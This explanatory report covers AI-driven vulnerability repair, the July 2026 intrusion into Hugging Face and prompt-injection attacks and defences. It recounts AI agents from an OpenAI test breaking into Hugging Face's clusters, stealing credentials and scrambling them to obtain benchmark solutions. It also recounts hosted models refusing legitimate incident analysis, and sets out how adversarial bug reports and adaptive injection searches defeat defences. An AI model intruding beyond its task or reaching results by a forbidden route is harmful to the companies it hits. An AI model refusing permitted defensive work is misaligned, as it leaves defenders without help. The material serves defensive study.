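DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open source and offered another $1.4 million in prizes for using them in critical infrastructure. Trail of Bits made a version of Buttercup that runs on an ordinary laptop with a small AI budget (*Buttercup is now open-source!*, 2025). Most of the other systems were harder to reuse because their makers had built them for large rented clusters and budgets of hundreds of dollars per task.

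*From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) announced that the Open Source Security Foundation would take in OSS-CRS, a Georgia Tech framework for running such systems and combining their parts. The foundation now also hosts FuzzingBrain, another finalist. OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) reports that by February 2026 contest teams had found bugs in the Linux kernel and in CUPS, the printing software used on Linux and Apple computers.

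Google DeepMind announced a repair agent called CodeMender in October 2025. It uses Gemini models with fuzzing, static analysis (examining code without running it) and a second model that checks the new code against the old for unintended changes. Google said open-source projects had accepted 72 of CodeMender's security fixes over six months, some in programs with millions of lines of code. Google's researchers review every patch before sending it to a project.

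That review makes CodeMender's patches more trustworthy, but it also means that the 72 fixes are partly the work of people. Google didn't say how many patches its researchers discarded or how many the projects rejected, so the acceptance rate is unknown. It is also unknown for the contest's 12 patches for real flaws, since a team can submit a patch that the maintainer never merges. At curl, a few of Anthropic's proposed fixes were nearly perfect and most needed human work, which is anecdotal but more informative evidence. Useful data would include the number of patches sent, merged unchanged, merged after editing, and later corrected.

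### Attacks through the repair system

A repair system that acts on reports from strangers gives attackers a way to change a project's code. Happe and colleagues warn about malicious patches and cite research showing that such attacks cost about a thousandth as much as defending against them, and that automated defences catch about 62% of the attacks. The cited study, *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (Przymus, Happe and Cito, 2025), examined a somewhat different attack, in which attackers wrote bug reports that led the repair system to write the harmful patches itself.

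The researchers used a small open-weight model to write 51 false reports about five well-known Python projects, and worked on private copies of the projects. Some were requests to remove an earlier security fix because it had supposedly broken something. Others were requests for insecure code or for tests that would leak passwords, and 13 were meant only to waste time. The repair system, SWE-agent running Claude Sonnet 4, produced a patch for every report. In 46 cases (90%), the patch did what the attacker wanted. Without the time-wasting reports, the figure is 33 out of 38 (87%).

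Several defences did poorly. CodeQL, a widely used static analysis tool, flagged none of the 51 patches, and 35 of them caused no additional test failures. GitHub's Copilot left security comments on 30 patches (about 59%), but it put only one of them in its high-confidence section, and a person still had to read the comments and decide whether a patch was malicious.

The 62% is the share of reports that at least one filter flagged before the repair started. The best single filter, OpenAI's o4-mini model with a short instruction, caught 47%. Przymus and colleagues also tried some of the filters on 100 ordinary reports from one project. The o4-mini filter wrongly flagged 3, but another filter counted in the 62% flagged 34, so the filters together must flag at least that many.

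This makes the combination much less attractive than it looks from the 62% alone. Suppose a project gets 1,000 reports and 10 are malicious. The single filter would catch about 5 and flag about 30 honest reports. The combination would catch about 6 and flag at least 337 honest reports, so maintainers would have to read more than 300 extra reports to catch one more attack, which few would do.

Writing a false report cost about $0.0003, and screening it with the best filter cost $0.0027, roughly ten times as much. Running the repair system cost $0.87 on average, more than a thousand times as much as writing the report. An attacker who sends 1,000 reports spends 30 cents and can make the project spend $870, plus the time of anyone who reads the patches.

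The study covers one repair system and models that are now old. The researchers thought that a human developer who looked closely would have stopped most of the attacks, though the requests to undo a security fix were harder to recognise. Sensible precautions are to let only trusted people start a repair, to run the system where it has no access to passwords, and to require a person's approval for any patch that removes a security check. Starting from an input that crashes the program, as the contest systems did, gives an attacker fewer options than starting from a written complaint because, unlike a complaint, a crash can't be false. The attacker could still choose a real crash and hope for a bad fix.

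### Removing whole classes of flaw

In one contest task, the same mistake appeared in five places in a large function. Three teams' systems repaired some of these flaws without an input that triggered them, and some systems recognised the pattern and fixed all five together. Programming languages and tools can similarly address a repeated mistake across an entire program.

C and C++ let a program write outside the memory it has reserved, as Larkspur does. Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Java normally prevent this. Google's Android team reported in November 2025 that it had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust, and had caught it before release. That is about 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. The comparison is Google's own, and people have had longer to search the older code, but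 the way vulnerabilities were counted is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Android achieved this result mainly by writing new code in Rust and leaving most of the old code alone.

Memory safety doesn't prevent other kinds of flaw. Java is memory-safe, yet 12 of the 18 real flaws in DARPA's count were in Java projects. The planted Java flaws included infinite loops and file names that let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder.

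A model can translate old C code that nobody wants to rewrite by hand into Rust. *Syzygy* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes translating Zopfli, a compression program with about 3,000 lines and 98 functions, into safe Rust. The researchers checked the result by running both versions on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. curl is about 60 times as long as Zopfli. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, but this method of checking has the same weakness as a test suite, because two versions can agree on every input tried and differ on the next one. A translation can also faithfully reproduce a mistake in the original's logic, such as a missing password check.

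An option in between that takes less work is to keep the C code and have the compiler add checks. CodeMender did this for parts of libwebp, an image library that attackers exploited in 2023 to break into iPhones. CodeMender added notes on how much memory each piece of data occupies, and the compiler uses them to stop the program before it writes past the end of that memory. An attacker can still crash the program by triggering such a write, but can't use it to take over the program.

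Formal proof gives the strongest assurance that code is correct. A person or a model writes down exactly what a program must do, then constructs a mathematical argument that the code does this for every possible input. A small checking program verifies the argument. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system core with 8,700 lines of C. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) report in *seL4* that testing had found 16 defects in the code and that the proof uncovered another 144. The proof took 11 person-years, plus 9 for tools and methods. Proving curl's 185,000 lines at the same rate per line would take more than 230 person-years. Models that can write proofs could reduce this a lot, and nobody has to trust the model's reasoning because the checking program verifies each step.

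People still have to trust the assumptions. The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some hand-written low-level code worked correctly. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested C compilers with random programs in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) and found errors even in CompCert, a compiler with a formal proof, but only in parts the proof did not cover.

The written requirement can also be incomplete. A proof that Larkspur never writes outside its reserved memory would cover both the 5,000 letters and the 100 emoji, but not an invitation of normal length whose title tells the hospital's AI assistant to forward messages to a stranger.

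## The Hugging Face intrusion as a test of defence

Repairs only protect against flaws that somebody has already found. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, through flaws it had not yet fixed. The company had to rely on detecting the intruders and limiting what they could reach. The agents came from an internal OpenAI test of its models' hacking ability, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face didn't know this when it published its first account on 16 July.

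### Why uploaded datasets are risky

A dataset is mostly tables, text or pictures, but it can also include instructions for opening it, such as where its files are and what code loads them. When someone uploads a dataset to a platform that processes it, a machine inside the company follows instructions written by a stranger. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in this process. One flaw exposed files, including passwords and keys, on the worker, the machine that processes datasets. The other let the agents run their own code on the worker.

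Larkspur also opens files from strangers, but a worker is a more valuable target than one person's mail program because it runs alongside the company's other systems. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* that dataset pipelines get almost no security scrutiny because teams treat them as plumbing.

### From one worker to several clusters

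Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July, which the forum user skybrian quotes at length in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The worker belonged to a cluster, a group of machines that share work. From the worker, the agents took control of the machine it ran on. They also obtained credentials from the cloud provider's metadata service, which gives each machine the credentials it needs, and then searched the cluster for more.

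Late on Saturday 11 July, the agents used a single stolen credential to gain administrator rights over several clusters. The credential belonged to a shared account that had these rights by mistake, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze. The agents also got into the internal network and gained permission to change source code, but a review found no unauthorised changes.

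| Weakness | What the agents gained | Control that would have limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Workers ran code from uploads inside the production cluster | A foothold in the company's systems | A disposable, isolated machine for each dataset, with no stored secrets |
| Workers could reach the metadata service | The underlying machine's credentials | Blocking workers' access to the service |
| A shared account had full rights on several clusters | Control of all of them | Least privilege: only the rights each account needs |
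| Stolen credentials stayed valid for a long time | Repeated access | Credentials that expire within hours |
| Nobody connected the weekend's alerts in time | Time to spread | Urgent alerts that reach a person on any day |

Isolation would have helped earliest, because the agents' code would have run on a machine with little worth stealing. After that, least privilege would probably have helped most, since one account's excessive rights turned a local break-in into a much larger one.

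Short-lived credentials are less reliable on their own. A one-hour credential stolen at a random moment works for another 30 minutes on average, far less than the roughly two and a half days the agents were inside. But an intruder who still controls the machine can take the next credential. These agents also stole a key that the cluster used to sign identity tokens, so they could issue valid new ones. The signing key therefore has to be stored where ordinary workloads can't read it.

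Hugging Face writes that a capable human attacker could have found the same weaknesses. The agents differed mainly in how many things they tried. Suppose a company gets 98% of its 200 security settings right, leaving four mistakes. An attacker who has time to test 20 settings at random has about a one in three chance of finding a mistake. An agent that tests all 200 finds all four. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), a report by security chiefs with input from Hugging Face, goes further and concludes that basic security measures alone can't stop autonomous agents. These measures still reduce the number of mistakes an agent can use and limit what it gains from each one.

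### Noticing the attack

Hugging Face uses language models to sort its security alerts, and says connecting several of these alerts revealed the intrusion. According to noze, however, the full timeline shows that several monitoring systems raised alerts during the attack, but Hugging Face didn't connect them in time or treat them as serious enough. Both accounts can be right if Hugging Face connected the alerts late. Roughly two thirds of the actions it recovered (11,569 of about 17,600) took place on the Saturday and Sunday. The team cut off the agents' network access on Monday.

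Combining alerts reduces false alarms. Suppose a company has four monitoring systems, and each raises a false alarm in one hour out of 20. Someone who responds to every alarm gets about 34 false ones a week and will soon stop taking them seriously. If the company instead wakes someone only when at least three systems raise an alarm in the same hour, enough false alarms will coincide by chance to wake them about once every 12 weeks.

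The calculation assumes that the false alarms are unrelated, but a routine software update could set off several systems at once. A slow attacker could also spread activity over many hours so that alarms don't coincide. A language model can help with both problems, for example by linking an odd login on Friday to an unusual file request on Sunday by the same account, but only if somebody acts on its findings in time. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

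The agents also behaved in ways that few human intruders would. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* lists several examples. The agents repeated actions that had already succeeded, ran pointless commands after very skilful ones, carried out many operations at once and left thousands of lines of meaningless text in the logs. Responders who see these signs can expect a fast, persistent opponent, but newer models may not leave them. The Cloud Security Alliance also recommends planting fake credentials, since agents currently have trouble telling them from real ones.

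Hugging Face contained the intrusion before OpenAI contacted it. This was a success for the defenders, but the containment came after the agents had obtained the benchmark solutions they were looking for.

### Reading 17,000 events

While stopping the intrusion, the investigators recovered logs from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base, according to the Hugging Face summary that Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. This gave the investigators an unusual advantage, since most victims have only their own records.

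Hugging Face used AI agents to read the log of more than 17,000 events. The agents put the events in order, collected traces that could identify the same intruder elsewhere, listed the credentials that the attackers had touched and separated real damage from decoys. An ordinary search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets because the attacking agents had scrambled the rest, which the investigators could read only after reproducing the scrambling method and its key. If Hugging Face had replaced only the credentials from the first search, most of the stolen ones would still have worked. Defenders therefore have good reason to replace every credential an intruder might have reached, and Hugging Face began a wider replacement as a precaution.

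Hugging Face says its AI agents did in hours what would usually take days, which is plausible. At one minute per event, one person would need about 283 hours to read 17,000 events. Hugging Face later grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters of related activity. Reading these at one minute each would take about 105 hours, or nearly three working days for a team of five.

But no controlled comparison supports the claim. Hugging Face didn't have a second team analyse the same logs without language models. It also published the full timeline two weeks after cutting off the agents, so "hours" can only describe part of the investigation. A fair test would stage an intrusion with known damage, give the same logs to similar teams working with and without language models, and measure how long each team took and how many stolen credentials it missed. Missed credentials matter because overlooking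 even one administrator's password could outweigh the time saved.

The attacking agents had left code from their test all over Hugging Face's systems, and it closely resembled rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Where the team couldn't tell the two apart from its analysis, it rebuilt the system from a clean copy. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* reports that the team rebuilt around a third of the company's infrastructure. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote the Cloud Security Alliance report, argues on the website of the training company SANS that rebuilding is better than trying to reconstruct an attack path that the agents may partly have made up.

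Some of the most reassuring findings came from ordinary records and did not depend on a language model's judgement. Network logs ruled out bulk copying of the database the agents had read, and the company's published software packages matched their expected digital fingerprints.

Outsiders still have to take much of this on trust, and accounts differ even on what was stolen. Hugging Face counts five datasets connected with the test, while the Cloud Security Alliance counts three partial ones. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises readers to be sceptical of such disclosures because they also advertise how capable the models are. OpenAI (2026) says it worked with the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the models did.

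### When the hosted models refused

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial models that run on their providers' servers. This meant submitting many real attack commands and exploits, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. According to noze, the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Krell had already run into the same problem and told SC Media that he still uses the older Opus 4.6 because newer models increasingly refuse legitimate analysis.

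The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran a compressed version on its own machines. It probably wasn't the most capable model available. CAISI found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on a software-engineering benchmark CAISI had built. But it was capable enough for the task, and neither the attack data nor the credentials in the logs left the company.

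The refusals are hard to avoid because a filter that looks for malicious content can't distinguish someone studying an exploit from someone building one (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). Suppose the hospital finds a strange calendar invitation in its mail and asks a model what the code inside it does. An attacker who bought the same invitation from another criminal might ask the same question to learn how to use it, and the correct answer would help them both.

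Suppose one in 100 people who submit such a request is an attacker. If attackers and responders submit the same text, reading it doesn't change the 1% chance that a given request comes from an attacker, so the filter can only allow all 100 requests or refuse them all. It can do better when the requests differ, for example if one person wants a list of stolen passwords and another wants the exploit to work against a new address. But attackers can split up their work and describe each part as an investigation.

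Identity checks add information that isn't in the text. Suppose a provider checks applicants' employers and roles in advance, and approves 95% of responders but only 2% of attackers. The share of attackers would fall from one in 100 to about one in 4,700 among approved users. These rates are invented, and a real check may be much less accurate. An intruder who has already stolen a company's passwords may also have the password to its approved AI account, so the provider should require a second proof of identity, such as a physical security key.

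The timing of the check also matters, because a company under attack can't wait several days for a provider to process an application. Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) that responders also can't risk having a provider flag their account during an incident. An arrangement made beforehand could name the approved staff, specify what analysis they may do and give them someone to call if a filter still blocks them. Hugging Face has since joined OpenAI's trusted access scheme.

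Lee thinks such exceptions aren't enough, and that companies need a model they have already tested. The SANS Internet Storm Center similarly recommends trying response tools on real malicious files before an incident. This advice is sound even for companies with approved accounts, because the provider's service could fail or the intruder could cut off the company's internet connection. Even with an approved account, a company would still be sending stolen passwords to another company.

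Running a large model takes suitable machines and people who know how to operate it. Hugging Face has both, but a small clinic doesn't, so it would do better to find a response company in advance that can run one. Downloaded models also carry risk. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors, which are hidden, exploitable flaws. A model that only reads logs can run without internet access, which makes a backdoor much less useful.

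### The dispute over open-weight models

The incident quickly became political. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, said it showed there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform without difficulty. His conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. The case shows how guardrails can hinder a defender, but it doesn't show how many attackers they stop, because OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards for the test. Hugging Face itself wrote, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

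On 24 July, Microsoft, Meta, Mozilla, Hugging Face and others signed Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged the US government not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. Three days later, many of the same companies launched the Open Secure AI Alliance. Its founding statement, Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, says that defenders need models they can inspect, adapt and run themselves. The alliance gives the example of Hugging Face, which it says could analyse the attack only because it had such a model. It also argues that relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure. It admits that people can misuse open models, but says they can misuse closed ones too.

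Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day in a company statement. He said that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. But he disagreed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought it at least as likely to help attackers more. Nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, and monitoring its use or keeping its guardrails in place is very difficult. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence could take years to produce and distribute.

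All of them have a commercial interest in the answer. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, and Hugging Face's business depends on open models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Anthropic has been accused of wanting to protect its closed models from competition, an accusation Amodei rejects.

Amodei's biological example applies only partly to software. A browser maker can send a fix to most users within days, much faster than anyone could vaccinate a population. The example fits equipment that never gets updates better.

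The disagreement is also narrower than it first appears. Sherman points out that a ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with only the American ones that refused to help. Amodei doesn't support such a ban either, partly because criminals would ignore it. The remaining dispute is over whether developers should release the weights of future models that are much better at attacking.

So far, each side can cite real cases. Hugging Face's investigation supports the alliance, while the PaperCut attacks and most of the ARTEX copies that the FBI examined relied on open-weight models from DeepSeek. These cases don't establish what would have happened without open models. The attackers might have tricked a hosted model into helping, and Hugging Face might have persuaded a provider to lift its restrictions.

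Evidence of how a release changes the number of successful attacks would decide between them. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a month and 10% succeed, which gives 100 break-ins. If a newly released model lets them make 2,000 attempts, defenders have to use it to push the success rate below 5% before the release does more good than harm. At 6%, there would be 120 break-ins, even though each attempt is less likely to work than before.

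Researchers could measure part of this by staging attacks on the same network four times, giving the new model to neither side, only to the attackers, only to the defenders, and to both. A side without the new model should still have whatever else it could get, such as an older open model or an approved account with a provider. Amodei wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models before release, and Sherman wants tests based on the experience of practising security staff. Both kinds of test would need to include defensive tasks, because a test of attack skills alone can't show which side gains more.

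It would also be useful to measure how capable a model has to be for defence. CrowdStrike has found that a specialised version of a small Nvidia model sorts security alerts better than much larger models, according to Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. This is CrowdStrike's own research, and sorting alerts is easier than investigating an intrusion. But if small models can also handle most investigations, developers could give defenders small models to run themselves and be more cautious about releasing models that write exploits well.

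The harm caused by refusals is easier to measure. Companies could record how often a hosted model blocked legitimate work during an incident, how long this delayed them and whether an approved account solved the problem. Under the alliance's proposed SAFE guidelines, companies would share findings about AI incidents and near misses in confidence. Their reports could provide these figures if they also covered incidents in which a hosted model worked without trouble.

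## Automated attacks on AI assistants and agents

The agents that broke into Hugging Face used a dataset containing instructions for the machine that opened it. In a prompt injection, the instructions can be ordinary sentences. Suppose a hospital clerk asks an assistant to summarise the unread email, and the assistant also has permission to send files. If one of the emails contains a request to send this week's canteen menu to an outside address, the assistant may send it. The menu is harmless, but the assistant could use the same permission to send out a list of patients.

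### Why a model confuses data with instructions

Ordinary software can keep data and instructions apart. Mostafavi (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, gives the example of database interfaces. A program sends the database a fixed command with a gap in it and supplies the missing value, such as a customer's name, separately. The database treats that value as data even if it looks like a command. Similarly, processors can block code from running in memory reserved for data.

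A language model has no such separation, because the developer's rules, the clerk's request and the emails all reach it as one sequence of text. The developer can put labels around the emails and tell the model to ignore any instructions inside them. But the labels and the rule are also text, and although the model usually follows the rule, it sometimes doesn't. Users also sometimes want the assistant to act on an email, such as a colleague's list of the documents she needs, so a strict ban wouldn't suit them.

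### How a program searches for an input that works

Attackers can write these texts by hand or use a program to search for them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that most such programs share. An attacking model proposes a text, and the program tries it on the target and scores the result. The program then keeps the most promising attempts, has the model revise them, and repeats the process. This resembles fuzzing, except that the attacking model can read the result of a failed attempt and guess why it failed.

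Developers often test a defence on a fixed list of known attacks, which can't show how well it holds up against this kind of search. If a filter blocks all 500 texts on a published list, it may have learned what makes a text malicious, or only some phrases that those texts share. The test can't distinguish the two, but in the second case an attacker who keeps revising will soon find a text that lacks those phrases and gets past the filter.

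### Twelve defences under attack

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

The researchers used four kinds of attacker. The first uses the model's internal workings to calculate which changes to a text would help the attack succeed. The second is a model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for attempts that come closer to success. The third has a model repeatedly rewrite the best attempts so far. The fourth is people. For each defence, they picked the attack they thought most likely to work.

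| Defence | What it does | Success of the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a carefully optimised safety instruction | 96–98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | 100% |
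| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter text with a separate model | over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a separate model | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a hidden test task | bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and compares | 76–95% |

On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office work while reading planted prompt injections, the fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The higher figure for MELON is for an attacker who knew how the defense worked.

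These rates don't predict how often a single malicious email would succeed. The reinforcement-learning attacker had 160 attempts at each case, in 32 sessions of five. Attackers on the filters could see how confident the filter was in each verdict, which a real attacker often can't. The benchmarks also differed, so the table can't show which defence is best. The results are still strong evidence that a near-zero success rate on a fixed list of attacks is a very poor measure of a defence's security.

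People did even better than the programs. More than 500 took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat all 40 challenges. On a smaller set used to compare the two, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time. Hundreds of people making separate attempts have an advantage over one program, so this doesn't mean that a typical person is a better attacker.

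*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives its attacker much less information. The attacker isn't told which defence is in use, only whether an attempt succeeded, which a real thief could tell from whether a payment arrived. It also has to write one text that works on assistants with different users and requests. The paper tested ten defences on five models and found that tests with fixed attacks often greatly overestimate protection. One defence, PIGuard, blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of attacks succeeded once the attacker could adapt.

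That is well below the 71% that Nasr and colleagues measured for PIGuard. The two tests differed in several ways, but access to the filter's confidence scores probably explains part of the gap, so providers have good reason to keep those scores private. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and newer ones may resist attacks better.

Small models remain a concern because they are cheap enough to run in many products. *CapLite* (2026) reports that 969 of 7,432 attacks (13%) succeeded against eight models defended by AgentDojo's version of Prompt Sandwiching. Even without attacks, the agents completed fewer than half of their ordinary tasks.

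### What repeated attempts add up to

If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, independently of the others, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100). An attacker who makes 69 attempts has an even chance. If training cut the success rate to 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would fall to about 10%, but an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would again have about a 63% chance.

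Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose one assistant in ten has a weakness that lets 10% of attempts through, while the other nine block every attempt. The average success rate is still 1%, but 100 attempts on a randomly chosen assistant have only about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. Sending the same text to the same model repeatedly may also add little, because those attempts are not independent either.

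An attacker who learns from failures is more likely to succeed than one whose attempts are independent. If each revision raises the chance of success by one percentage point, from 1% on the first attempt to 10% on the tenth, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 43%. With ten independent attempts at 1% each, it is less than 10%.

Limiting retries helps most when attackers have to practise on the assistant they want to deceive. If a hospital blocks a sender after ten suspicious emails, the attacker gets ten attempts. But many attackers can open their own account with the same assistant and practise there, where nobody at the hospital sees the failures. They can also spread their attempts across many mailboxes. An email that works 1% of the time and reaches 10,000 mailboxes deceives about 100 assistants, even if each mailbox receives it only once.

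### Training the model against generated attacks

One defense is to generate attacks with a program and train the model to ignore them. OpenAI has reported doing this for its browser agent, which reads web pages and acts on them for the user. This adds no extra steps when the model runs, and users don't have to change how they work.

StruQ, MetaSecAlign and Circuit Breakers are defences that train models on adversarial examples collected or generated beforehand. Nasr and colleagues' new attacks got through all three almost every time. The researchers compare this with earlier work on image recognition, where training gave real protection only if developers kept generating new attacks against the model during training, and even then only against the kinds of attack used.

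This is a reason to expect better defenses from a developer that keeps attacking its latest model than from one that trains on an old list of attacks, but it doesn't guarantee that those defenses will hold. The loss in usefulness depends on how often the trained model ignores legitimate instructions. If it ignores one in 50, it will skip about two of the 100 requests a clerk forwards each week. Developers therefore have to test trained models on ordinary documents that contain legitimate instructions as well as on attacks.

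### Limiting what a deceived model can do

Google DeepMind designed CaMeL on the assumption that some text will deceive the model. CaMeL uses two models. One receives the user's request but none of the emails, and writes a short program to carry out the request. The other reads the emails and extracts information, such as a date or an address, but can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program and, as *ToolFence* (2026) explains, records where each piece of information came from and what the assistant may do with it.

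When the clerk asks for a summary of the unread email, the program fetches the messages, has the second model summarise them and displays the result. It contains no step for sending a file, and the request for the canteen menu can't add one. If the clerk instead asks the assistant to send the menu to the address in a supplier's email, the program includes that step. The software records that the address came from an email, and a rule can require the clerk's approval before the program sends anything there.

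The rule holds however cleverly the attacker words the email, because the software enforcing it doesn't interpret the wording. An email can still get the second model to write a false summary, and the clerk may act on it. Approval also works only if people read what they approve. A clerk who sees 50 approval requests a day will probably start approving them without reading them, so the rules should require approval only for actions that could do real harm.

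CaMeL requires extra computation and preparation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and found that the median task needed 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output as with no defence. *ToolFence* also found it much slower than filters and changed prompts. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) notes that developers must describe in advance what form each tool's answer will take, because CaMeL has to write its program before it sees any results. The paper describes this as a modest, one-time job.

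The more serious problem is that this design works worst for requests that leave the action open, which are the ones that most need protection. If the clerk says "deal with whatever the supplier is asking for", nobody can write the complete program without reading the email. The assistant has to refuse, ask the clerk or let the email's contents determine what it does next. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed far more often on requests like this than on requests that name the action. They also point out that people usually leave at least some details to the assistant.

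Progent is a lighter version of the same idea. It derives rules from the user's request and checks each tool call against them before the call runs. In Ma and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o-mini, five defences nearly stopped the fixed attacks, but of these only Progent remained effective against the adaptive attacker. The researchers conclude that most of the ten defences either are insecure or make the agent much less useful.

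Limits of this kind should probably be the first defense for an assistant that can send files or make payments, with training as the second. Training alone may be enough for an assistant that only suggests newsletter headlines, because it can do so little damage. Defenders can also exploit the same weakness in attacking agents by planting misleading text for them to read.

### When finding and fixing deters an attacker

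A defence with gaps can still be good enough if looking for them isn't worth an attacker's effort. Majumdar and Chavan (2026) work out when this is true in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a choice and the other sees it before responding. Here the defender decides how much to spend on testing and on incident response, and the attacker then decides how much effort, if any, to put into finding a vulnerability.

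The defender's spending determines two rates. The discovery rate, *m*, is how fast the defender finds and removes a vulnerability that nobody has exploited yet. The repair rate, μ, is how fast the defender ends a compromise, so the average compromise lasts 1/μ. For the attacker, *v* is the gain per unit of time that a compromise lasts, *r* is the rate at which a unit of effort finds vulnerabilities, and *c* is the cost of that unit.

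The attacker stays away when *m* × μ is at least *v* × *r* / *c*. If the attacker makes a very small effort, *a*, the chance of finding the vulnerability before the defender does is about *ra*/*m*, and success is worth *v*/μ on average. The expected gain is therefore about *vra*/(*m*μ), and the cost is *ca*. If the gain is no larger than the cost, the effort isn't worth making. A larger effort isn't worth making either, because each further unit of effort adds less to the gain than the one before.

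Majumdar and Chavan's example sets *v* at 4 and both *r* and *c* at 1, which makes the threshold 4. Their formulas give these results for different defensive rates:

| Discovery rate, *m* | Repair rate, μ | *m* × μ | Chance of compromise | Average time compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 29% | 0.29 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 29% | 0.15 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0% | 0 |

Doubling the discovery rate or the repair rate lowers the chance of compromise equally, because the attacker takes both into account. Doubling the repair rate also shortens the compromises that still happen, which halves the average time compromised again. But faster repair may cost more than faster discovery, and full deterrence may not be worth its cost. In the example, the defender loses 8 for each unit of time compromised. Deterrence is the cheapest option only if raising the discovery rate by one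 costs 1 or less, or raising the repair rate by one costs 0.25 or less. At higher prices, the defender does better by accepting some attacks.

Under the same formula, if automated search with AI cuts the attacker's cost to a tenth, the threshold rises from 4 to 40, and a defender who improves both rates equally needs about 6.3 for each instead of 2. Limiting what a deceived assistant can do lowers the threshold because it reduces what the attacker can gain. If tighter permissions lowered *v* from 4 to 1, the starting rates in the first row would be enough to deter the attack.

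All of these numbers are illustrative, as Majumdar and Chavan acknowledge, and nobody has fitted them to real attacks. The model assumes an attacker who knows how good the defence is and cares only about profit. That may describe a criminal group fairly well, but a government that wants one particular document may keep going at a loss. The model also assumes that the waiting times for discovery and repair are random and independent, and it covers only one vulnerability at a time. An attacker who can use the same text against thousands of organisations spreads the cost of finding it across them, which makes deterrence harder than the formula suggests for any one organisation.

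For prompt injection, the hardest assumption to accept is that a repair works, because blocking one text may leave its paraphrases untouched. The paper examines this problem separately. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful texts, each round of testing has at least a 1% chance of finding any given one that remains, and every repair is permanent. After 991 rounds, the defender has at least a 95% chance of having fixed all 1,000. Repairs that stop a whole family of similar texts make this much faster. But if conversations and documents can grow without limit, new attacks keep becoming possible, so some may always remain even though the defender eventually fixes each particular one.

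Later training can also undo repairs to a model. Majumdar and Chavan suggest collecting every confirmed attack and testing each new version against all of them. The collection should also include legitimate requests that the new version must accept, because otherwise a filter that blocks everything would pass.

### Settings files for coding assistants

An attacker doesn't have to deceive the model if the software around it takes commands from a file. In November 2026, Google described intrusions by a group it calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE at cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe. Reddy (2026), in *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware*, says the group is suspected to be North Korean.

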